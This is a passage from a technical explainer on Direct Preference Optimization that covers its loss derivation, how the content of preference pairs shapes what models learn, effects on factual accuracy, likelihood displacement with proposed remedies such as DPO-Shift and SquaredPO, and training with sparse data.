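$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best possible model.

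This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$. The loss is the negative log probability of the preference that the annotator expressed. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

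$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ is the increase since training began, in nats, in the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is itself a cross-entropy, but it scores a choice between two answers instead of a choice among tokens.

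### One pair, step by step

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so $m=0$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.5=0.693$. If $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 nat, making it 2.7 times as likely, and lowers the rejected answer's by 1 nat, then $m=2$, $\sigma(0.2)=0.550$, and the loss is 0.598. For the loss to fall to 0.1, the margin would have to grow to about 22.5 nats.

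The gradient shows how strongly each pair pushes on the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, drops to 0.45 in the example, and is below 0.1 at a margin of 22.5 nats. If the model moves 22.5 nats in the wrong direction, the weight is above 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make a model's output degenerate.

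The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. The margin would also be 2 if the chosen answer had lost 3 nats and the rejected one 5, which is how likelihood displacement can arise.

### What the two answers differ in

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning. For each answer, it adds up the same token log probabilities as cross-entropy, and the annotator's judgment only determines which sum to raise. What the model learns depends on how the two answers differ. Here are four invented pairs for the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?":

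| Chosen | Rejected | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932." | "It opened in 1923." | Favouring the true date |
| "It opened in 1932. It is a famous landmark." | "It opened in 1932." | Writing more |
| "Great question! It opened in 1932." | "It opened in 1932." | A chattier tone |
| "It opened in 1923, to the delight of the whole city." | "1932." | Vivid writing and a false date |

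In the first pair, the two answers are identical up to the date. The shared tokens contribute equally to both sums and cancel, so nearly all of the training signal falls on the date. Ordinary cross-entropy would spread the signal over the whole sentence. DPO can therefore put the weight on the word that carries the meaning, as critics of cross-entropy want.

In the second pair, both answers share the first sentence, so it cancels and the choice is whether to stop after it. Suppose the model's probability of stopping there falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The short answer's log-probability falls by 0.92 nats, the long answer's rises by 0.47, and the loss falls to 0.626, whatever the second sentence contains. Learning to continue also lowers the loss on every other pair in which the longer answer won, whereas learning the date of the bridge helps with very few. Thousands of pairs can reinforce a general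 habit, so it is probably easier to learn than any one fact.

The answers in a real preference pair usually differ in several ways at once. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a question about Australia's capital. An annotator may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the bare answer "Canberra". DPO would then make the false answer more likely, because it is designed to favor whichever answer the annotator preferred.

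A preference label also doesn't show how good the answers are, so the loss treats a pair of good answers and a pair of poor ones alike. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model should imitate both answers if they are good and neither if they are poor.

When a language model supplies the labels, they also depend on its instructions. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 and people compare DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with those of PPO, the older reinforcement learning method. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which one better covered the important points, and 54% when asked about conciseness as well. People chose them 58% of the time. Under the simpler instructions, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

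### Does DPO make answers more accurate?

With general preference data, the record is mixed. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several methods that all started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was at least as accurate, and at least as concise, as a reference answer. For summaries, a separate classifier looked for claims that the source did not support. These are the percentages that passed, with sampling that mostly picked the likeliest tokens (a temperature of 0.1):

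| Test | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | Conciseness, SFT | Conciseness, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 76.1 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 62.0 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 31.7 |
| Harder, multi-step instructions | 75.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 | 31.1 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 83.0 | 82.8 | 53.8 | 54.1 |

DPO clearly improved accuracy on one test and made answers much less concise on three. The two results may be connected because the judge's definition of accuracy included completeness, which favours longer answers. On summaries, the only test of fidelity to a source, DPO made no difference. But when answers were sampled directly from the models' probabilities (a temperature of 1), DPO was more accurate on all four tests, by 2.5 to 9.2 points, and 81.2% of its summaries passed, compared with 75.8% for SFT. Preference training may have made the model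 less likely to pick an odd token, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The DPO model was also trained on safety data that wasn't used to train the SFT model, and the judge's accuracy ratings matched people's only 78% of the time.

Chaduvula and colleagues got worse results from standard DPO. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10. DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, and lowered it in the other two.

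The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to label every answer as factual or not, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers wherever the chosen one was false and the rejected one true. They also created extra false answers by having a language model insert plausible errors into correct ones. Their method, F-DPO, trains on these pairs and gives more weight to those with one true and one false answer. It had a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO in all seven models. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 42.4% before preference training, 30.2% after DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. One model, Gemma-2-2B, still hallucinated slightly more after F-DPO than before any preference training.

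GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so some of this improvement may reflect that model's mistakes and biases. But F-DPO also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, where the right answers are fixed in advance.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, report perhaps the clearest contrast between kinds of preference pairs, although they were studying something else. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before DPO and 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of general preferences, but it got worse at biology, economics, health, history and law. After DPO on pairs of a right and a wrong answer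 to MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 46.6% of unseen questions correctly. Both runs used the same loss function, though some of the second gain must come from practice on the same kind of exam.

Several projects therefore use factual accuracy to decide which text in each pair is preferred. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scores the truthfulness of the claims in each answer and chooses the answer with the higher average. The scores come either from checking claims against reference texts or from the model's own confidence, which is informative only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries ranked by several automatic measures of consistency.

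Length can still affect the training signal when answers are ranked by facts. In *FLAME* (2024), DPO on factuality pairs led to more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, but the DPO models also tended to write longer answers than the SFT models. On biographies, DPO increased errors more than correct facts. The SFT versions produced about 20 correct facts and 20 to 21 errors, while the DPO versions produced 22 to 26 correct facts and 25 to 37 errors.

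*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) controls for length when it selects pairs. For each prompt, the model writes ten answers, and a program measures the share of claims in each that are correct. The procedure then picks the pair with the largest difference in that share, provided the difference exceeds 10 percentage points and the answers' lengths are within about 10% of each other. This produced 3,700 pairs. Without the limit on length, a model could learn to avoid errors by writing less. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that address length.

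### When the model cannot represent the ideal answer

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can match $\pi_r$ exactly. A real model has billions of adjustable weights, but there are far more possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues study what DPO does when the model cannot match $\pi_r$.

Every model implies a reward for each answer, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO picks the model whose implied rewards best predict the preferences, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it occurs in the data. These weights matter only if the ideal model isn't available, in which case they determine which errors the chosen model makes.

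Their example has three answers to one prompt, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable weight $\theta$. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. The model can't make the middle answer more likely without making the best one less likely. Now suppose the data almost always compare the middle answer with the worst. People prefer the middle answer 73% of the time, and the model can match this only by raising $\theta$. With $\beta=1$ and no other comparisons, $\theta$ ends up at exactly 1:

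| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction in this example even if every label is accurate, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help. RLHF does well with the same limited model, provided its reward model has learned the true rewards, because it maximises the average reward over all the answers the model gives, not only those the annotators compared. DPO would also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if most comparisons had been between the best answer and the middle one.

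The mix of preference pairs therefore affects semantic fidelity. If most pairs contrast a polished answer with a clumsy one and only a few contrast a true answer with a false one, training may favor polish over accuracy in a model that cannot fit both kinds, even if every factual pair is labeled correctly.

It is unclear how much this matters in large models. The mathematical analysis covers large values of $\beta$, which keep the model close to where it started, whereas Janiak and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training answer. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express, so that this part doesn't distort the weights. With UltraFeedback as training data, AuxDPO reached 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 27.1% for DPO. With MMLU-Pro pairs, it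 reached 52.0%, against 46.6%. These large gains are what one would expect if misspecification were a real problem, but the extra numbers might help for other reasons too.

### Making the margin depend on meaning

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, propose putting meaning into the loss itself. Their method, SA-DPO, requires a larger margin for answers that differ more in meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SA\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m-\tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

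Here $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings, and $\tau$ sets the scale. The main experiments used a $\beta$ of 1 and a $\tau$ of about 3.4. With these values, a pair of answers with a similarity of 0.5 starts with a weight of 0.85, and a pair of near-paraphrases with a similarity of 0.98 starts with a weight of 0.52. DPO gives both pairs a starting weight of 0.5.

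The argument for a margin is that a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong consider two answers so alike that no available model can score them very differently. Ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss but counts as a full ranking error. They prove that the usual losses therefore have no meaningful guarantee for neural networks, and that requiring a margin provides one. But the proof depends on pairs of near-synonyms, where a wrong ranking does the least harm to meaning. A fixed margin also forces a model to separate interchangeable answers, so they scale the margin by distance.

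In a test on 100 pairs of nearly identical answers, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. This suggests that SA-DPO separated the synonyms further, although Mohri and Zhong take it as a sign that SA-DPO correctly relaxes the demand on synonyms. SA-DPO subtracts a positive number inside $\sigma$, which can only raise the loss for a given margin $m$, so a lower loss requires a larger margin. Mohri and Zhong report margins of about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, which agree with this. At zero distance SA-DPO is identical to DPO, so it never trains the model to ignore a preference between paraphrases and only strengthens the training signal from the other pairs.

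The results on ordinary preference data are better. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, SA-DPO ranked 79.0% of the more distinct pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth, it ranked 70% correctly, compared with 59% for DPO and 65% for SimPO, a related method with a fixed margin. On 200 prompts, a ranking model preferred SA-DPO's written answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time, though with so few prompts the true figure could be from about 52% to 65%. None of these tests measured factual accuracy or fidelity to a source.

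F-DPO also subtracts a margin, and so does RDPO, one of the methods that Viano and colleagues propose. They differ in where the margin comes from:

| Method | Size of the required margin |
|---|---|
| SA-DPO | Distance between the answers' embeddings |
| F-DPO | Fixed if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, otherwise zero |
| RDPO | How much higher a rater scored the chosen answer |

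RDPO had the highest average win rate of the methods that Viano and colleagues compared on two benchmarks of general answer quality, across three starting models. Its ratings add the missing information about how much better the chosen answer is, but if the rater favors long answers, the trained model will too.

The source of the margin matters most when a single word decides the meaning. Frias's change from "withhold" to "administer" has a similarity of 0.96, so SA-DPO would give the pair a margin of only 0.14 and a starting weight of 0.53, barely more than in DPO. A harmless answer in quite different words would get a larger margin. Chaduvula and colleagues set F-DPO's margin at 100 nats for any pair of a true and a false answer, however similar the wording. With $\beta=0.1$, such a pair would start with a weight above 0.99 and stay there until the true answer had gained more than 50 nats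 on the false one. The extra weight helps only if the labels are right, so someone or something still has to check the facts.

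## Why can Direct Preference Optimization make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this gap can widen while both answers become less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, suppose the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the rejected answer's by 12. The gap grows by 10 nats and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen answer. Many research groups have observed this effect, known as likelihood displacement. How much it harms meaning depends on which other answers become more likely.

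### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to the answers in the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a model that minimises this loss will still do so if you shrink the probabilities of all the answers in the data to a prompt by the same factor and spread the rest of the probability over any other answers. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. Dividing both by 100 leaves the loss unchanged and puts 99.7% of the probability on answers that no annotator compared.

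The KL penalty in the derivation of DPO doesn't prevent the preferred answer from becoming less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. If $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the penalty for that answer is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 37%. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model under the weaker objective gives every answer in the data, including the preferred one, at most 37% of its original probability. Such an outside answer is likely to exist when the data contain only two answers to a prompt.

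Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also often the easier way to widen the margin. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, either doubling the first or halving the second adds 0.69 nats to the margin. But doubling the first takes 0.2 of the probability from other answers, while halving the second moves only 0.001. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) show in *3D-Properties* that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen answer's by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected one, which is 100 here.

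They trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers became more likely at first, then less likely as probability moved to the two unseen answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) and *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, report the same rise and fall.

### From "No" to "Yes"

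In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined the simplest possible case, a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained three models with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt at a time, and averaged the results over up to ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training:

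| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no" | "Yes" in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
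| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. In Llama's first row, the chosen token lost almost all its probability, but much of it went to tokens in the same meaning class. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign. When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, probability also went to their opposite, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement.

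One explanation concerns the model's last step. At each position, the model computes a hidden vector, and each vocabulary token's raw score is the inner product of that vector and the token's own output vector. For one-token answers, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, so any component the two output vectors share cancels.

Here is an invented example with two coordinates. The first represents agreement with the statement, and the second some other property of the words. "No" minus "Never" is $(0,2)$, so the update contains nothing about agreement. Suppose the hidden vector moves by half that, $(0,1)$:

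| Token | Output vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 1) | +1 | 80% | 74% |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −1 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | (3, 2) | +2 | 10% | 25% |

The margin has grown to 2 and the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained the most probability because it has more of the second property than "No" does.

Real training also changes the output vectors, and this change favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stayed fixed, a chosen one-token answer could never become less likely. This counts against a rival explanation, the "squeezing effect", which *MaPPO* (2025) describes as DPO moving probability from all other answers to the one that was already most likely. The original analysis of that effect assumed a fixed hidden vector, so it cannot fully explain displacement.

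### A similarity score for longer answers

For longer answers, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^- -\|H^+\|^2.$$

The first term measures how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second measures how much training on the chosen answer raises its probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. The exact theorem weights each pair of positions by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Since about 69% of these coefficients were positive, they are all set to one in the score as a simplification.

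They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

Similar pairs did the most damage in an experiment on safety. Razin and colleagues took two instruction-tuned models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. DPO instead lowered refusal rates on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests.

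In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The two refusals said nearly the same thing in different words, so making the rejected one less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Refusal rates fell both when training used only pairs of refusals and when it used only pairs of compliant answers.

Yan and colleagues found that displacement in their toy network was milder when the model was already likely to produce both answers, as it is when it generated them itself. But using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent displacement, which still occurred in the refusal experiment, where the models had generated the answers.

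Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does such harm. DPO has made many models better at following general instructions. Questions of that kind often have many good answers, and probability can move among them harmlessly. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful, and several groups have seen DPO lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. A question about a date is similar, except that many different sentences can give the correct date.

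### Updates that spill over to other answers

Kim and colleagues propose that preference pairs also interfere with one another. They collected 64 prompts, each with a chosen answer, a rejected one, an unrelated one and a close paraphrase of the chosen one. After a single DPO step on one pair, the chosen answer and its paraphrase became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and the unrelated answer's probability hardly changed. Some of DPO's effect therefore spreads to other answers with the same meaning as the chosen one.

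When Kim and colleagues took one training step on all 64 pairs together, many chosen answers became less likely. They suggest "semantic spillover" as a potential cause. If training on one pair makes an answer less likely, a similar chosen answer in another pair can become less likely too. This fits Razin and colleagues' analysis, in which adding pairs can make the drop larger even when the pairs don't contradict one another. But Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify which pairs interfered.

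When training on a single pair, Kim and colleagues found that the chosen answer's probability rose after one step on full-length answers. Razin and colleagues found that it fell over 100 steps on single tokens that were already very likely. These differences in setup could explain why the results seem to conflict. Both results are also compatible with Yan and colleagues' toy network, in which the probability rose and later fell.

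### Answers that differ by one word

The clearest training example about meaning is a pair of answers that differ only in the decisive word, because no other difference can explain the preference. These answers are also about as similar as two answers can be.

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one answer into the other. They showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. But when Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group and only slightly less likely in the others.

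Edit distance predicts displacement poorly because it counts changed tokens, while displacement depends on hidden vectors. "No" and "Never" share no tokens, and two refusals may share none either, yet both kinds of pair caused severe displacement. A longer rejected answer also tends to raise the CHES score, because hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra token adds more positive terms. Many of the highest-scoring pairs had a long rejected answer and a short chosen one, which makes their edit distance large.

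Two identical answers have a CHES score of zero, and a pair that differs by one word should usually score close to that. The score cannot exceed zero when $H^+$ and $H^-$ have the same magnitude, but it can be well above zero when the rejected answer is long. A one-word difference can therefore be risky without being the worst case.

The position of the decisive word changes what can go wrong. In "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923", the shared beginning cancels out of the loss, so if each year is one token, the comparison reduces to the one-token case. The two years' output vectors are probably similar, so the update may not reinforce what they share, and some third year could gain probability.

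When the decisive word comes first, the words after it can also make the chosen answer less likely. Suppose the chosen answer is "Withhold the study drug" and the rejected one is "Administer the study drug". DPO pushes the probability of "the" up after "Withhold" and down after "Administer", each in proportion to one minus that probability. If "the" has probability 0.95 after "Withhold" and 0.90 after "Administer", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10. The hidden vectors at the two positions are nearly the same, so both pushes act on nearly the same prediction, and "the" becomes less likely in the chosen answer too. The CHES score doesn't capture this effect because it sets all the coefficients to one.

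The danger seems moderate in practice. The results for edit distance were mild, and F-DPO reduced hallucinations even though some of the false answers in its training pairs were made by inserting errors into correct ones. But those pairs may have differed by more than one word, and F-DPO also differs from DPO in other ways.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy adds the chosen answer's cross-entropy loss, with a weight $\lambda$, to the DPO loss. This adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\|^2$, which is never negative, to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes. In the refusal experiment, an added cross-entropy term prevented the drop in refusals. However, this term partly returns training to rewarding one exact wording, including any errors in it. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty term to the loss. Yan and colleagues describe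 a trade-off between preventing displacement and still learning from the comparison.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the rejected answer's implied reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. If the log-probabilities of both answers fall by 10 nats, the changes cancel out in DPO. With $f=0.9$, they add up to $-10+9=-1$, so the loss rises. They had reason to expect this to help, because in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, an update that made the rejected answer less likely would also have made the chosen one less likely. In one pair they show, both answers say that Dan got coke out of the cooler, and they differ mainly in that the chosen one calls Dan "the protagonist".

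With $f=0.95$, perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. The lower perplexity did not clearly make the models better. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Some other settings beat DPO, with scores up to 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen. A smaller $f$ makes the margin smaller, so the model ranks fewer pairs correctly. The factor also has to stay below 1, since $f=1.05$ made Llama write unreadable text.

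*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected answer's likelihood, but only once that answer is already very unlikely. This also reduces the downward effect on the chosen answer's likelihood, which recovered in the experiments. In some runs, though, the rejected answers also became more likely.

Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with another divergence. It uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ in place of $t\log t$, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its original probability. The new function is lowest at $t=1$, where the probability is unchanged. In the loss, each answer's $\beta$ is then divided by $t$, so $\beta/t$ grows as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, if the chosen answer's probability stays the same and the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 2 nats, the loss is 0.21, compared with 0.60 in DPO. Further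 training therefore has less loss left to remove.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model. These are the percentages of comparisons that each trained model won:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO's benefit was mostly in preventing damage from long training, since even its best result was barely above 50%. Chosen answers still became less likely, but by less than with DPO. Of the chosen answers that became less likely during the first pass, 99.6% continued to do so in every later pass with DPO, compared with only 4.2% with SquaredPO. The small deficit after one pass was not statistically significant. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty with its minimum at $t=1$ or above is necessary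 to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to lower the preferred answer's probability, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than the added cross-entropy term did. But it left only about 18 of some 370 pairs, which is a serious drawback when pairs are scarce. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, while keeping more brought back the drop in refusals.

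A filter of this kind favours pairs that differ in both meaning and wording, such as a refusal and a compliant answer. It would probably discard the pair "withhold" and "administer" along with the pairs of interchangeable refusals, because the hidden vectors within each pair are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still contain useful information, even if they don't suit a loss based on the margin. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a change that lowers both probabilities would not qualify.

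## What works when training data are sparse?

Strict filtering of preference pairs can prevent likelihood displacement, but it leaves very little training data. Many projects have little data from the start, though the kind they lack varies. A small language may have few texts of any kind. A translation archive may hold many sentences but only one approved translation of each, so the model trains on a single wording for every meaning. A company may have plenty of text but only a few hundred preference pairs. These shortages call for different methods, because a method that needs less of one kind of data often needs more of another. For instance, a semantic reward can give credit for wordings that aren't in the reference text, but training its scorer first takes text.

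### Few texts

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, measured what happens to cross-entropy training as examples run short. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same:

| Training examples | Passes over the data | Accuracy on new questions | Loss on training data | Loss on new questions |
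|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 78.7% | 0.033 | 0.770 |
| 28,300 | 15 | 83.9% | 0.123 | 0.403 |
| 283,000 | 8 | 88.7% | 0.200 | 0.280 |

A model that always gave "same" and "different" a probability of 50% each would have a loss of 0.693. The model trained on the smallest dataset was right almost 79% of the time but had a higher loss, because it was very confident when it was wrong. Cross-entropy training on few texts therefore harms a model's calibration more than its accuracy.

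Repeating examples was less effective than adding new ones. In about 15 minutes of training, two passes over the full dataset gave an accuracy of 86.8%, while ten passes over a tenth of it gave 83.3%. A different objective can't supply the missing examples either. At best, it improves learning from each text or better preserves the base model's existing abilities.

### One reference for each input

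When each context has only one reference, the model learns from whichever valid wording happened to be written. More references would fix this, but translators and editors rarely write several versions of the same text.

One way to get more from a single reference is to contrast it with what the model would have written. Vieira, Castaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this with a company's translation memory, an archive of translations that people have approved. They had Llama 3 8B translate each English segment and formed a preference pair, with the archived translation as the chosen answer and the model's own as the rejected one. These pairs require no annotators. The training loss was that of Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO):

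$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen answer.

With 14,700 segments, CPO scored at least 6.6 COMET points higher than SFT. It also came close to or beat SFT on the full archives of 217,555 segments for Brazilian Portuguese and 162,360 for Korean. The SFT figures came from an earlier experiment, and nobody read the translations to check the COMET scores. Both languages have plenty of text, so the result concerns a shortage of company material, not of text in the language.

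The pairs don't necessarily teach meaning. For "store changes", the model wrote "gravar mudanças" and the archive has "armazenar as alterações". Both are valid Portuguese translations, so this pair trains the model against a valid paraphrase. That is useful to a software company that wants the same term in every menu. If the goal is only semantic fidelity, such a pair helps only when the model's own translation was wrong.

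### When one answer always wins

A shortage of preference pairs causes trouble inside the DPO loss itself. Take two answers to one prompt, and let $q$ be the share of comparisons that the first one wins. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference equals that share, $\sigma(\beta m)=q$, so the ideal margin is

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and an answer that wins 80% of the time, the ideal margin is 13.9 nats. If the answer wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ideal margin is infinite and the best model gives the other answer a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty no longer restrains the model in this case. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because dividing an infinite margin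 by a larger number leaves it infinite.

In small datasets, the labels for a comparison are usually unanimous even when people's preferences are divided. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. Three annotators have a 51% chance of all choosing it, and with a single annotator the recorded share is always 0% or 100%. One time in five, that single annotator chooses the answer most people like less, and the loss trains the model toward that answer just as strongly.

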